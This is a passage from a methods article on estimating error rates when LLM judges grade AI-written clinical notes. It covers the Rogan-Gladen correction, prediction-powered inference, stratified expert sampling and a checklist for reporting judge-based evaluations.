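The rubric may not explain all of this improvement, because the graders and the items also changed. The first two graders were successive versions from one model family and graded 171 details, while the other two came from different families and graded 683. But the rubric did change the grades. When models from a single family graded with and without it, the two sets of grades had a kappa of only 0.39, and the grades with the rubric were harsher.

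Two clinicians, one from outside the study, regraded 32 findings from real notes and broadly agreed with the rubric. They gave the same grade in 25 cases and were one grade away in the other seven. But "critical" was hard to define. The physician on the team reviewed ten facts that the pipeline had called critical, and agreed on only one in a blind review and on six after considering more context. The physician considered all ten clinically important, however. Since the pipeline flags a note only if a critical fact is missing, a stricter definition of "critical" would lower both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

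### From flagged notes to faulty notes

The share of drafts that an evaluator flags isn't the share that are faulty. Take a hypothetical clinic with 1,000 AI-written notes, 200 of which have an omission. Suppose it uses the single-call omission judge, which detected 36.9% of omissions in the benchmark and flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The expected number of flagged notes is

$$0.369 \times 200 + 0.062 \times 800 = 73.8 + 49.6 \approx 123$$

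About 60% of the flagged notes have an omission. But the judge misses 126 of the 200 faulty notes, so 14% of the unflagged notes still have one, compared with 20% of all notes.

If the detection and false-alarm rates are known, the true share of faulty notes can be estimated from the flag rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{12.34\% - 6.2\%}{36.9\% - 6.2\%} = 20\%$$

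Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The accuracy of the corrected estimate depends on the accuracy of the two error rates. The table shows how the estimate for the clinic changes with different error rates when the flag rate stays at 12.34%. The alternative false-alarm rates are the ends of the study's 95% interval.

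| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Estimated share of faulty notes |
|---|---|---|
| 36.9% | 6.2% | 20% |
| 30% | 6.2% | 26% |
| 36.9% | 3.1% | 27% |
| 36.9% | 12.3% | 0.2% |

The false-alarm rate matters most here because most of the notes are complete, but the study measured it on only 112 complete notes. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. If the notes are treated as independent, the interval for the clinic runs from about 3% to 33%. Running the judge on an unlimited number of the clinic's notes would narrow that interval by only about 11%. Testing the judge on a larger set of complete notes would narrow it much more.

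The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the clinic as in the benchmark. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* warns that none of its thresholds carried over to the real vendor notes. At least 90% of the benchmark's complete notes scored the 10 needed to pass, compared with only 56% of the vendor notes in which reviewers had found no fault. The judge flagged about 58% of all the vendor notes. With the benchmark's error rates, the formula gives an impossible estimate that 168% of these notes are faulty. Reviewers had confirmed an omission in 33%.

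### Combining judge scores with expert labels

The clinic can avoid relying on the benchmark's error rates by having experts label a random sample of its own notes. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines such a sample with the judge's verdicts on all the notes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. For a simple rate, the estimate is

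$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{s}_{\text{all}} - \bar{s}_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

where $\bar{y}_{\text{sample}}$ is the share of sampled notes that the experts find faulty, and $\bar{s}_{\text{sample}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{all}}$ are the shares that the judge flags in the sample and among all notes. The weight $\lambda$ is higher for a more accurate judge. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the experts' labels.

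Suppose clinicians read 100 of the 1,000 notes, chosen at random, and find omissions in 22. The judge flagged 15 of those 100 notes but only 12.3% of all 1,000, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of faulty notes than the full set. The correction multiplies the difference between the judge's two rates by a weight and adds the result to the clinicians' 22%. In practice, software estimates the best weight from the data. At the error rates in this example, the weight is about 0.45, so the corrected estimate is 22% + 0.45 × (12.3% − 15%), or 20.8%.

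The judge adds surprisingly little in this case. Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert labels the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

Here $N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of labeled notes, $N$ is the total number of notes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the clinic, $\rho^2$ is about 0.14, so adding the judge's verdicts makes 100 labels about as informative as 114. They would be as informative as 156 labels at a $\rho^2$ of 0.4, and 217 at 0.6. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using for this purpose. The omission judge could still help clinicians find notes to correct, but the clinic could estimate how common omissions are almost as well from the clinicians' labels alone. Those labels give a margin of error of about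 eight percentage points, roughly half the margin from correcting with the benchmark's rates.

Lee and colleagues also calculate when their correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of expert labels used alone. A judge that is equally accurate on sound and faulty drafts must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to improve precision, even under the most favorable conditions. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another set.

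The choice between the two methods also depends on where the labels come from. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, identify conditions in which prediction-powered estimates are more precise than the correction for error rates. But Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates become biased if the labels come from a batch with a different share of faulty drafts. The correction remains valid if the judge's error rates stay the same. The vendor notes show that these rates may change, so fresh labels are safer than old ones.

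Comparing two systems usually requires labels for both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
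| Error-rate correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma, so correcting both with the same error rates gave a worse result than no correction. Prediction-powered inference correctly identified the better-scoring model but greatly overestimated its lead. The judge was grading exam answers, but a judge could also be less accurate on one drafting system's patents than on another's.

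A simpler use of the judge's scores is to choose which drafts the experts label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sort the outputs into groups by judge score and sample each group in proportion to its size. They average the human verdicts, weighting each group by its size. In their main tests on human preferences, with ten score groups, adding a correction based on the judge's scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

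Liu and colleagues found that uneven sampling, such as having experts read mainly the flagged drafts, can increase the error when the judge is confident about drafts on which human verdicts vary. In the clinic, the judge did not flag 126 of the 200 faulty notes. Clinicians who read only the flagged notes can find out how many flags are right, but not how many omissions the judge missed.

### What to report

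Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for reporting results from LLM judges. Together with the problems above, they suggest that a report on long drafts should state:

- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, and whether anyone adjusted the judge using the same labels that tested it
- whether the test used real drafts, planted errors or both, and how the team chose the drafts or made the errors
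- who the experts were, what they had to judge, how often they agreed with one another, and how the team counted ties
- the detection and false-alarm rates for single drafts at the threshold in use, with confidence intervals, for each type of fault
- the written standard for severity, and how well graders agreed when they used it
- whether each correlation is across systems or across drafts, and which systems the test included
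- whether the published rates are raw or corrected, by what method, and with how many expert labels
- for a comparison of systems, the judge's error rates on each system's drafts

If the detection rate is barely higher than the false-alarm rate, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favorable result.
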